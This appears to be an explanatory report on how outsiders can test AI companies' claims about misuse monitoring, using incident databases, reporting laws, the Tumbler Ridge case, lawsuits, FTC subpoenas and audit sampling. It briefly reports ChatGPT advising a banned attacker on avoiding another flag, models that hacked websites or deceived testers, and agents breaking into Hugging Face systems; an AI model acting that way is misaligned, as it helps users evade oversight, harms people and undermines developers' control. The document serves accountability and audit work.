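The gaps in the Pirkkala column could mean that OpenAI's software missed the boy, that a reviewer dismissed a flag, or that OpenAI banned him and he carried on elsewhere. These would be different failures. The Tumbler Ridge column is fuller because OpenAI explained its handling of the account after the attack, under pressure from the press and the Canadian government.

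### Testing a claim against recorded cases

The following procedure works for most claims about monitoring.

1. Search both databases by company, product and type of harm. Use ordinary words such as "stabbing" as well as the categories, and try the languages of the countries concerned.
2. Make a table with one row per event. Match entries by place, date and people involved, and move lawsuits, apologies and official inquiries into the row of the event that led to them.
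3. Date the conversations, if possible, as well as the harm. A company's promise in March can't be broken by a chat that took place in January, even if the attack or the lawsuit came later.
4. Decide which stage failed, and write "unknown" where the evidence doesn't show it. Usable harmful help in a transcript indicates a failed refusal. Failed detection means that the software never flagged the conversation. If OpenAI confirmed misuse and left the account open, enforcement failed.
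5. Look for better evidence in court files and police statements, and ask the company to fill in the unknown stages.

It is often hard to tell from an incident report whether a company's safeguards failed. The OECD's *South Korean Woman Used ChatGPT to Plan Fatal Drug Poisonings* (2026) describes a woman in Seoul who asked ChatGPT about the lethal effects of mixing prescription drugs with alcohol and then poisoned drinks, and two people died. Nurses and worried parents ask the same question, and OpenAI's rules allow neutral factual questions. Unless she revealed her intention in the chat, there may have been little for ChatGPT to refuse or for a classifier to flag. The police cited her questions as evidence of intent, so the court file may contain enough of the conversation to show whether she did.

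Checking when incidents happened can rule out most of the cases that a search finds. For example, O'Leary said on February 26, 2026, that OpenAI would, under its new criteria, refer an account like the Tumbler Ridge attacker's to the police. Six of the 148 records in Atherton's list for May to July link ChatGPT to killings, attacks or threats against other people, but five of those events date from February to May 2025, before the statement. Those five can't show that OpenAI has broken its new promise, though they may show that its old criteria were poor.

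The sixth is the killing of doctoral students from the University of South Florida in April 2026. Someone reportedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and concealing evidence, before and after the deaths. Only the earlier questions could have led to a referral that prevented the deaths. If OpenAI's reviewers saw those questions, found warning signs like those in the Tumbler Ridge account and didn't call the police, the case would be strong evidence against O'Leary's statement. If the software never flagged the questions, the failure was in detection, which the statement doesn't cover.

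### Why counts cannot give a failure rate

Journalists sometimes treat the number of records as a measure of harm. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that, according to the AI Incident Database, incidents had risen 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024 and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. Those figures may reflect a real increase, but they also depend on how much journalists write about AI and how much time the database's editors have.

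Kosovo shows how strong the editors' influence can be. At least 15 of the 148 records from May to July concern Kosovo, which has under two million people. Atherton says that reports of manipulated media around an election there prompted him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. His search made the database more complete, but a reader who looked only at the counts might think that AI fakery had suddenly surged in Kosovo.

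The OECD's monitor depends even more directly on the news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts its entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. If child safety's share rises and privacy's falls, editors may only have changed what they cover. According to the monitor's home page, incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention.

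Successful monitoring rarely appears in either database. Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near harm only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage, such as a bank clerk stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice. This usually excludes cases where a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The rule is reasonable for a database of harms, but a chatbot that refused a million dangerous requests and answered one could appear in the database only for the request it answered.

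A failure rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of conversations or attempts at misuse. If one company has six recorded incidents and its competitor has two, but the first has ten times as many users, the first has fewer incidents per user. Even that comparison assumes that the press covers both companies equally. A police officer may mention ChatGPT by name because it is famous, but call a less familiar product "an AI chatbot".

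*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* examined more than 750 individual incident records and concluded that some uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that a company's monitoring works.

### Estimating the cases that nobody listed

When two lists cover the same kind of event, their overlap can roughly indicate how many events are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, known as capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

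Suppose one list has 60 cases of attacks planned with a chatbot, another has 40, and 12 cases appear on both. The second list contains 12 of the first list's 60 cases, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all cases, then its 40 cases are a fifth of the total, which must be about 200:

estimated total = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

Together, the lists contain 88 different cases (60 + 40 − 12), so about 112 of the estimated 200 are missing from both. The estimate is imprecise because only 12 cases appear on both lists. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to about 191, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 120 to 265.

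The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other, and that every case has some chance of being on each list. Neither assumption holds for databases that draw on the same news stories.

Suppose there were 1,000 cases and the press covered 200 of them. The first list includes 30% of the covered cases, which is 60, and the second includes 20%, which is 40. If inclusion in one list is independent of inclusion in the other, they should share 6% of the 200, or 12. These are the numbers in the example, so the estimate is again 200. That is the number of cases the press covered, so the method misses the other 800. The estimate would be the same if there were 10,000 cases and the press still covered 200, because neither list can include a case that no journalist wrote about.

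The estimate falls further if both lists favor famous cases. Suppose that 50 of the 200 covered cases made international headlines and 150 appeared only in local papers. The first list has 40 of the famous cases and 20 of the obscure ones, while the second has 30 and 10. The expected overlap is 24 famous cases (40 × 30 / 50) and about one obscure case (20 × 10 / 150). With roughly 25 shared cases, the estimate is about 95, less than half of the 200 that the press covered.

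Missed matches, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If a checker misses four of the 12 matches between entries, the overlap drops to eight and the estimate rises to 300. A local fraud case with an unnamed victim would be harder to match than Tumbler Ridge.

A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on the press, such as all the cases in which a police force found chatbot conversations on a suspect's phone. The estimate would still cover only misuse that could come to police attention, leaving out people whose plans came to nothing or who weren't caught. The estimate from the two news-based databases is probably a minimum, provided that the checker has matched the entries carefully.

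### What the law makes companies report

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting, and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. The public databases rely heavily on citizen reporting. A legal duty to report could reveal incidents that no journalist has heard of, but only if the law's definition of an incident includes them.

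California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the statute limits to four situations:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come true.
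- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

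New York's RAISE Act, as amended before taking effect, closely follows California's definition but sets a shorter deadline. The EU's AI Act uses a broader definition for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, under which a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines.

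| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, for these models |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | No undue delay; under the code, from 2 days for critical infrastructure and 10 for a death to 15 for serious harm to health |
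| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | An annual summary without company names, from January 2027 | Annual reports by the office | No duty to publish individual reports |

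California's 24-hour rule applies only to incidents that meet the statute's definition, so SB 53 does not require a company that finds a user planning to stab a colleague to tell the police or anyone else.

Most of the misuse in the public databases falls outside the American definitions. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people, but nobody stole a model or lost control of one, and the case doesn't meet the requirements for a catastrophic risk. The Seoul poisonings and the Pirkkala stabbing don't qualify either, and neither do fraud with cloned voices, the sexualised images that Grok made, or a month in which a company's classifier stopped working and nobody got hurt. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that SB 53 didn't require a report even when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI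 models.

The EU definition could cover an attack with a single victim if the chatbot's answers contributed to it. It did not apply to the Pirkkala stabbing, which took place more than two months before the reporting duty began. After a similar attack today, the company would have to judge whether its model had led to the harm, and it could argue that the attacker would have found the same information elsewhere. GAO's four attack plans wouldn't count under any of the three laws, since they harmed nobody.

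Mandatory reports also depend on the monitoring a checker wants to test. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor detection may have less to report than one that looks carefully. A regulator could reduce this problem by comparing the reports with police records and the public databases, and asking about cases the company didn't mention. SB 53 helps a little by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to also accept reports from the public.

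None of these laws has yet given outsiders an official summary. California's first is due from January 1, 2027, and it will contain anonymised totals, so readers won't be able to use it to check a particular company's claim. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If a company announces that it had no critical safety incidents in 2026, that could be true even if its monitoring missed every attacker who used its chatbot that year. A journalist should ask the company how many deaths and serious injuries it has linked to its products, and in how many of those cases its software had flagged the user beforehand.

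## Records obtained through leaks, lawsuits and legal orders

A company can decline to tell a journalist whether its software flagged an attacker, but it has less choice once an employee talks to a reporter, a court orders it to produce records, or a regulator demands them. OpenAI faced all three in 2026. Much of what outsiders know about its monitoring comes from one case, the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

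### The Tumbler Ridge sequence

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose user was describing scenarios of gun violence. Mother Jones (2026) reports that employees debated whether to alert the police, but company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold for a referral and only banned the account.

On February 10, 2026, the user, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later. The public learned of the account only around February 20, when The Wall Street Journal reported the company's internal debate. OpenAI acknowledged that it had flagged and banned the account, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The police confirmed that the company had contacted them after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were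 contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then called OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa to explain its threshold (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). The meeting took place on February 24. Two days later, under this government pressure, O'Leary disclosed in her letter to Solomon that the attacker had used a second account after the ban. The public had learned of the first account through a leak.

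### What worked, what failed and what OpenAI chose

Detection worked on the first account, which software flagged and people reviewed eight months before the attack. O'Leary's letter doesn't give the date of the first violent message, so readers can't judge how quickly the software flagged the account.

OpenAI already had a system for recognising people who return after a ban, but it failed to detect this user's second account. The company found that account once it had a name to search for, so the account presumably contained a name or some other identifying detail. If the first account contained the same detail, which OpenAI could check in its records, a routine comparison might have linked the two accounts months earlier.

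The attacker apparently left a plainer clue by using the second account to tell ChatGPT about the ban. Mark Follman, a Mother Jones editor who reviewed large parts of the chat history, reported this and said the chatbot gave advice on avoiding another flag. It sometimes refused requests for violent material, but the attacker still obtained some. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account and got no answer. Either detection failed the second time, or the systems flagged the account and a reviewer dismissed the flag or nobody acted on it.

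OpenAI's decision not to call the police was a policy choice, for which it cited users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that police sometimes respond badly to real ones. According to CP24 (2026), British Columbia's premier, David Eby, argued that companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds and called for a national minimum.

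The case doesn't settle that argument. Suppose that in one year reviewers see 2,000 accounts as worrying as this one, and one of the users later attacks someone. Referring all 2,000 would give the police a chance to prevent the attack, but they would also have to look into 1,999 people who were not going to hurt anyone. Canada would need to know how many such accounts reviewers actually see to choose a sensible threshold, and OpenAI has not published that number.

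It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, though there is much stronger evidence that the ban was inadequate. Police already knew the attacker and had visited the home after a fire in 2023. At one point they had also confiscated guns there and later returned them, but those guns were not used in the attack.

### The promises made to Canada

Solomon spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early March. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the minister said Altman had agreed that OpenAI would apply its new referral criteria to cases it had already flagged and report to the RCMP any that now qualified. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the conversation and the stronger criteria but did not specifically confirm the review of past cases.

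A retroactive review would make the new threshold much easier to assess. If OpenAI reread 1,000 old cases and referred five more, the change was small. If it referred 300 more, either the old threshold was far too high or the new one is low enough to give the police a lot of extra work. The review could not find anyone the software had missed, and it would work only if OpenAI still had the conversations.

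Outsiders can partly check this promise without OpenAI's help. The RCMP could say how many of the referrals it has received since March concern accounts that OpenAI flagged before then. Zero would mean that OpenAI had not done the review, had found nothing to report, or had sent its referrals elsewhere, so outsiders would then need to ask how many old cases the company reread.

O'Leary wrote in February that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the new criteria "several months ago", but she did not say when reviewers started using them. OpenAI could have reopened the June case under those criteria before the attack only if reviewers were using them before February 10.

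OpenAI also promised a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk and returning offenders, which Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine. On April 10, he announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing its own report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). As of early December, there was no sign that the institute had published it.

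Access to protocols gives the institute much less information than access to logs. From these written procedures, the institute can learn the threshold, who applies it, how quickly they must decide, and whether they have to look for a banned user's other accounts, but not how often staff follow the rules or what the software misses.

The shooting illustrates the difference. By O'Leary's account, OpenAI in 2025 had automatic detection, human review, a referral threshold and a system for catching returning users. An inspector who read the procedures that summer could have marked all four as present while the attacker went on using ChatGPT. To find the problem, the inspector would have needed records of banned users and the accounts they opened later, a random sample of flagged cases with the reviewers' decisions, and a sample of conversations that nobody had flagged.

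Even Solomon was negotiating without the central evidence, the attacker's conversations. BetaKit reported that OpenAI had not shared them with the Canadian government when he spoke to Altman, although the police had them.

### How lawsuits open records

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The demands must be proportionate to the needs of the case. If a company objects, a judge decides. The judge can also issue a protective order, which limits who may see the documents and what they may use them for.

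The largest known disclosure of chat logs began with a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI by The New York Times and other publishers. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. In January 2025, they complained to the court that OpenAI was deleting some of the evidence. In May, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve the data (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and API outputs that OpenAI would otherwise have kept for 30 days. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

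Making a company preserve records can help a checker as much as making it disclose them, because the company would otherwise routinely delete conversations that its monitoring missed. Companies in the United States must also preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A victim's lawyer should therefore write to the company within days of an attack, name the accounts if possible, and ask it to keep flags and review decisions as well as conversations.

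In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million logs with users' identities removed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), OpenAI had not explained how handing over the logs would endanger users' privacy when a protective order was in place. OpenAI (2025) replied in a court filing that the handover would be "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal district court, and out of proportion to the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026 (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026).

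OpenAI had offered to search the 20 million logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this, and Stein agreed with her, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In a lawsuit about misuse, if OpenAI searched for harmful conversations with its own classifiers, it would leave out the ones they miss. With the whole sample, the other side's experts could apply their own definition of harmful and count how many the classifiers missed.

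A sample of this size would be large enough to measure even rare misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 is misuse, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 200 cases, with a sampling error of roughly 14% either way (1.96 × √200 / 200). Finding those cases would be harder, because reading all 20 million conversations at one minute each would take about 333,000 hours. The experts would need their own software and would have to estimate how many cases it missed.

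If identities are removed, an expert can't tell which conversations came from the same account, and so can't recognise a plan spread over several of them. Giving each account a code number would link its conversations without revealing a name, but it wouldn't link a banned user's old account to a new one. The expert would also need the flags and review decisions for the sampled conversations, because the text alone doesn't show whether the company noticed misuse or how it responded.

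In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They date from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Comparing logs from before and after a safeguard's introduction is a direct way to measure its effect, which Reuters could only approximate when it retested Grok with 98 requests. But the protective order keeps these logs from the public, so a journalist can't use the publishers' copy to study attack planning.

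### When private chats become public

The public has a stronger claim to evidence once someone has filed it with a court. On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI and Altman had asked her to keep the conversations sealed in the lawsuits that victims, their families and the British Columbia government have brought. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes her reasons.

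OpenAI cited the police investigation to justify sealing, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy. It also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed sealing, and nobody there had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month. Corley found a blanket seal especially inappropriate because the press had already revealed many of the conversations, so the earlier leak helped to open the official record.

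OpenAI's remaining argument was that ChatGPT is covered by the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts providers from disclosing the contents of users' electronic communications. Corley held that OpenAI had failed to show this, but other courts don't have to follow her. If one of them decides that the Act does apply, victims in other cases may find it much harder to get an attacker's chats from the company.

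Corley set the release for December 8. Conversations about making explosives and other weapons will stay out of it for now, while the two sides work out a narrow proposal for filing them under seal. That is a sensible precaution, though it removes some of the best evidence of whether ChatGPT refused dangerous requests. The lawyers can still argue about those exchanges, but the public can't check who is right. Readers of the rest can look for answers to these questions:

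- When did the attacker start using the second account, and how long after the ban was that?
- Did the second account contain the kind of material that had led OpenAI to ban the first?
- How often did ChatGPT refuse, and did the attacker get the material later anyway?
- Does anything in the first account name a target, a method or a time, which would cast doubt on OpenAI's finding that it showed no credible and imminent planning?

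Conversations alone won't show whether software flagged the second account or what reviewers wrote about the first. The plaintiffs would need to obtain records of both through discovery, then file them or present them at trial.

Criminal cases are another source of records. The Tallahassee television station WCTV obtained the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University from a state's attorney's office, Mother Jones reported. By comparing the times in the chat with the police timeline, the station found that ChatGPT had answered a question about operating a shotgun less than three minutes before the first victim was shot. A flag at that point could not realistically have brought the police in time, so his earlier questions about the legal fate of school shooters and the busiest hours at the student union matter more for judging monitoring.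 OpenAI said it identified the account after learning of the shooting, but did not say whether its software had flagged those questions beforehand.

CNN, citing court papers, reported that a boy had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare for the school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland. That makes it harder to explain the case as a single missed message, but the details reported from the papers don't show what OpenAI's monitoring did in those months.

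### Allegations, evidence and findings

Seven families sued OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge in federal court in San Francisco in April. They allege that the company failed to alert the authorities after flagging the account for "gun violence activity and planning", Michigan Public (2026) reported. They also allege that ChatGPT was a defective product. Thirty more lawsuits followed in September, after mediation failed. Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from the mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). A settlement might well have kept the records private.

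The quoted flag is damaging because it sounds like OpenAI's own verdict on the user, but "planning" may only be the name of a broad category that also includes people writing crime novels. To know what the flag meant in June 2025, a reader would need the category's definition, the score, and the share of accounts with the same flag that reviewers later confirmed.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged that OpenAI's system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sets of numbers could be correct. Such scores would show that the company had a warning while the user was alive only if they came from the company's records at the time, and not from lawyers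 who later ran saved chats through a moderation tool.

Court files mix several kinds of statement, and news reports don't always keep them apart.

| Document | Example | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The families' claim that OpenAI was negligent | The plaintiffs make this claim and will have to prove it |
| Company's own admission | O’Leary's statement that OpenAI banned the account but made no referral | Probably true, since it hurts the company, but possibly incomplete |
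| Log | The attacker's conversations | What the user typed and ChatGPT answered, if the copy is complete |
| Ruling on procedure | Corley's order to release the conversations | The public may read them; she did not decide who was at fault |
| Settlement | None so far in the Tumbler Ridge suits | Usually no admission or finding of fault |
| Verdict or final judgment | None so far in the Tumbler Ridge suits | A finding on the evidence, open to appeal |

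Altman's April letter to the town falls between two of these rows. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. The letter confirms that the company made no referral, which was no longer disputed, but doesn't establish that the law required one.

Anyone can follow the American cases through PACER, the federal courts' online records system, which charges by the page. The non-profit site CourtListener offers many of the same documents free. The most useful documents are often exhibits attached to minor motions, because they may contain original emails or policies that the complaint only paraphrases.

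### Subpoenas and the rule against deceptive claims

Regulators can demand records before they accuse anyone. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

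The FTC sent these civil investigative demands on October 14. Each was more than 50 pages long, and the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. With both kinds of document, investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew at the time. The incidents behind the investigation mostly involve unreleased models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so misuse by customers may be a small part of the investigation.

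American law prohibits deceptive business practices, including statements likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the customer's decision. Under a related FTC doctrine, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If a company says it catches most misuse, an outsider would need its logs to prove otherwise, but the FTC can ask for the evidence the company had when it made the claim. If it had none, the claim can be unlawful even if nobody ever measures how much misuse the company misses.

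The FTC has used the doctrine against Workado, which sold a tool for recognising AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that tests on general-purpose text had found an accuracy of 53%. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. A similar case about an AI company's misuse monitoring would be harder, because few companies publish a percentage. A statement such as "We aim to revoke access immediately" describes an intention, so the FTC would first have to show that customers reasonably take it as a promise about results.

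A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand for records, and if the company refuses to comply, the agency has to go to court to enforce it. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. The law also exempts documents obtained through these demands from public records requests, so journalists may see nothing until the agency files a complaint or announces a settlement, and may never see anything if it drops the case.

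The FTC's investigation was still growing at the last public report. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, and that a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. OpenAI has promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. A subpoena shows only that the agency wants information, so the number a company receives doesn't measure its safety.

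*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims. The allegations are unproven, but the lawsuits give nine states access to discovery. Requesting every internal estimate of how much misuse ChatGPT's monitoring misses would test OpenAI's statements better than collecting more bad conversations.

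### Whistleblowers and leaked accounts

The public might have learned of the June 2025 decision much later without the leak to The Wall Street Journal. Employees who disclose such information take a considerable risk. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose valuable equity. The company dropped these terms after the news site Vox revealed them.

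California's SB 53 now forbids large AI developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking that law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The statute protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and suitable people inside the company, but not the disclosure of documents to a newspaper. A single school shooting would usually fall short of its definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee who believed that OpenAI was ignoring a potential attacker would probably have to rely on other laws. Those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to call the police may have been legal.

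The EU's whistleblower rules are broader in that they can protect a person who goes to the press if the authorities have failed to act on a report or if the public is in imminent danger. Employees should get legal advice before copying anything, since the protection depends on the country, who receives the documents and what they contain. They should also avoid taking users' conversations if a policy document or a table of counts would prove the same point.

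One leaked case can't show how often something happens. A collection of leaked cases will make reviewers look worse than they are, because people rarely leak the file of a banned user who did no harm afterwards. The Tumbler Ridge leak, for example, concerned a decision in a case that ended in eight deaths. The people who leak also see only part of the process. A reviewer may know that managers rejected a referral without knowing what legal advice the managers had received.

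Mother Jones's reporting shows how to weigh such testimony. An unnamed AI expert told the magazine that if someone with a corporate ChatGPT account began to fantasise about violence, there was "probably no visibility into that". The word "probably" suggests that the expert was inferring this rather than describing something they had seen. Under its terms for these accounts, OpenAI reserves the right to monitor them for safety, so the claim is about what the company does in practice. A reporter could ask OpenAI how many corporate accounts it flagged for violence in the past year, and check the claim with a second insider who has worked on those accounts.

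Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which is a reason to look for confirmation of its reporting. OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the ban and the decision not to call the police, and O'Leary has confirmed the second account. Follman's account of what the attacker and ChatGPT wrote to each other is based on chats he has seen and sources he has not named. The release on December 8 should let anyone compare many of his quotations with the originals.

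## Giving auditors access to monitoring records

Leaks and lawsuits mostly reveal cases that ended badly. Finding out how often a company's monitoring works requires an audit, an independent check of the company's claims that uses non-public information. The auditor has to examine a fair sample of the logs, including conversations that nobody flagged. EY did a similar check of Meta's content moderation figures, but used Meta's own criteria. An auditor of misuse monitoring would also have to judge individual conversations independently.

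### From a claim to a published result

Suppose a chatbot company claims that between July and September its software flagged at least 90% of the conversations in which users sought help with a violent attack, and that it banned those users within a day. Before looking at any data, the auditor and the company agree in writing which products the claim covers and what counts as seeking help with an attack. The definition needs worked examples because reviewers will have to judge borderline cases, such as a thriller writer who asks how quickly the police would arrive. The auditor also lists the traffic that the company doesn't keep, such as traffic from customers with zero data retention, because the audit's results can't apply to it.

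The auditor then chooses the sample, because a company that picked it could leave out embarrassing cases, as well as any that its software can't recognise. Each week, the company supplies a numbered list of all conversations without their text, and the auditor picks numbers at random and asks for those conversations. Proving that the list is complete is a separate problem. Sampling ideally begins at the start of the quarter. If the company deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in October can no longer examine those from July.

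Reviewers read the flagged and unflagged conversations mixed together, without knowing which were flagged or what the company decided. Two people judge each conversation, and a third settles disagreements. If they find that 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen flags were misuse, the software's precision is 60%, give or take three percentage points. Comparing their judgements with the company's decisions shows how many real cases its staff dismissed, and any misuse they find in the unflagged conversations is misuse the software missed.

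The auditor also runs a seeded test. A few people at the company have to know which conversations the auditor planted, so that nobody reports an invented attacker to the police, but the staff who review flags should not know.

For every confirmed case, the auditor then records when the software flagged it, when a person reviewed it, and when the user lost access. Small losses at each stage add up. If the software flags 90% of cases, reviewers confirm 90% of those, and 95% of the resulting bans take effect within a day, the company has banned only 77% of the users in time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95). The auditor should also look for new accounts belonging to banned users, since OpenAI overlooked the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. Finally, the auditor should ask police whether they received the referrals recorded in the log.

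The published report should give the sample sizes, the margins of error, the products it doesn't cover, any records the company withheld and any changes it requested. It should also explain when its findings expire. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The findings of a monitoring audit could lapse when the company introduces a new classifier or changes a threshold.

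### What 59 seeded cases can prove

Suppose the auditor plants 59 independent cases and the software flags all of them. If the software's recall on such cases were 95%, it would catch all 59 only about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048), and even less often if its recall were lower. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that recall on cases of this kind is at least 95%.

Software with a true recall of 98% would miss at least one of the 59 cases about 70% of the time, so it would usually fail the test even though the claim is true. The auditor can allow for one miss by planting more cases, but has to decide this beforehand. An auditor who adds cases after each miss until the result looks good will approve too many bad systems.

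| Recall to prove, with 95% confidence | Cases needed if the software misses none | Cases needed if it may miss one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers are valid only if the cases are independent. Fifty-nine rewordings of one request provide little more evidence than a single case, because the software will probably catch all of them or miss all of them.

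Recall is also likely to be higher on seeded cases than on real misuse. People who write test cases tend to make the harmful purpose recognisable, and they may borrow from published examples that the developer has already used to train its classifier. A real attacker may spread a plan over several weeks, write in slang or a less common language, or mention the plan once in a long conversation about something else.

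Auditors can narrow this gap by basing their seeded cases on conversations that monitoring is known to have missed, such as those in court files. They can also compare the classifier scores of seeded cases with those of real cases that reviewers have confirmed. If the seeded cases typically score far higher, they are too easy. This comparison still favors the company, because its software caught most of the confirmed cases.

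### Searching the unflagged conversations

A seeded test covers only the kinds of misuse that the auditor thought of. To find other kinds, reviewers have to read real conversations that the software passed over, and almost all of these are harmless. If one unflagged conversation in a million is missed misuse, the auditor needs a random sample of about three million for a 95% chance of seeing even one case:

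1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ = 0.95, so n ≈ 2,996,000

Reading the conversations at one minute each would take about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people. Finding a single case would still give little indication of how many there are.

Auditors therefore sample more heavily from conversations that the classifier scored as risky but did not flag. Suppose 100 million unflagged conversations contain 100 missed cases of misuse, and 80 of these are among the 100,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold. A random sample of 10,000 from that group should contain about eight cases. An auditor who finds eight would multiply by ten, because the sample is a tenth of the group, and estimate 80 cases in the whole group.

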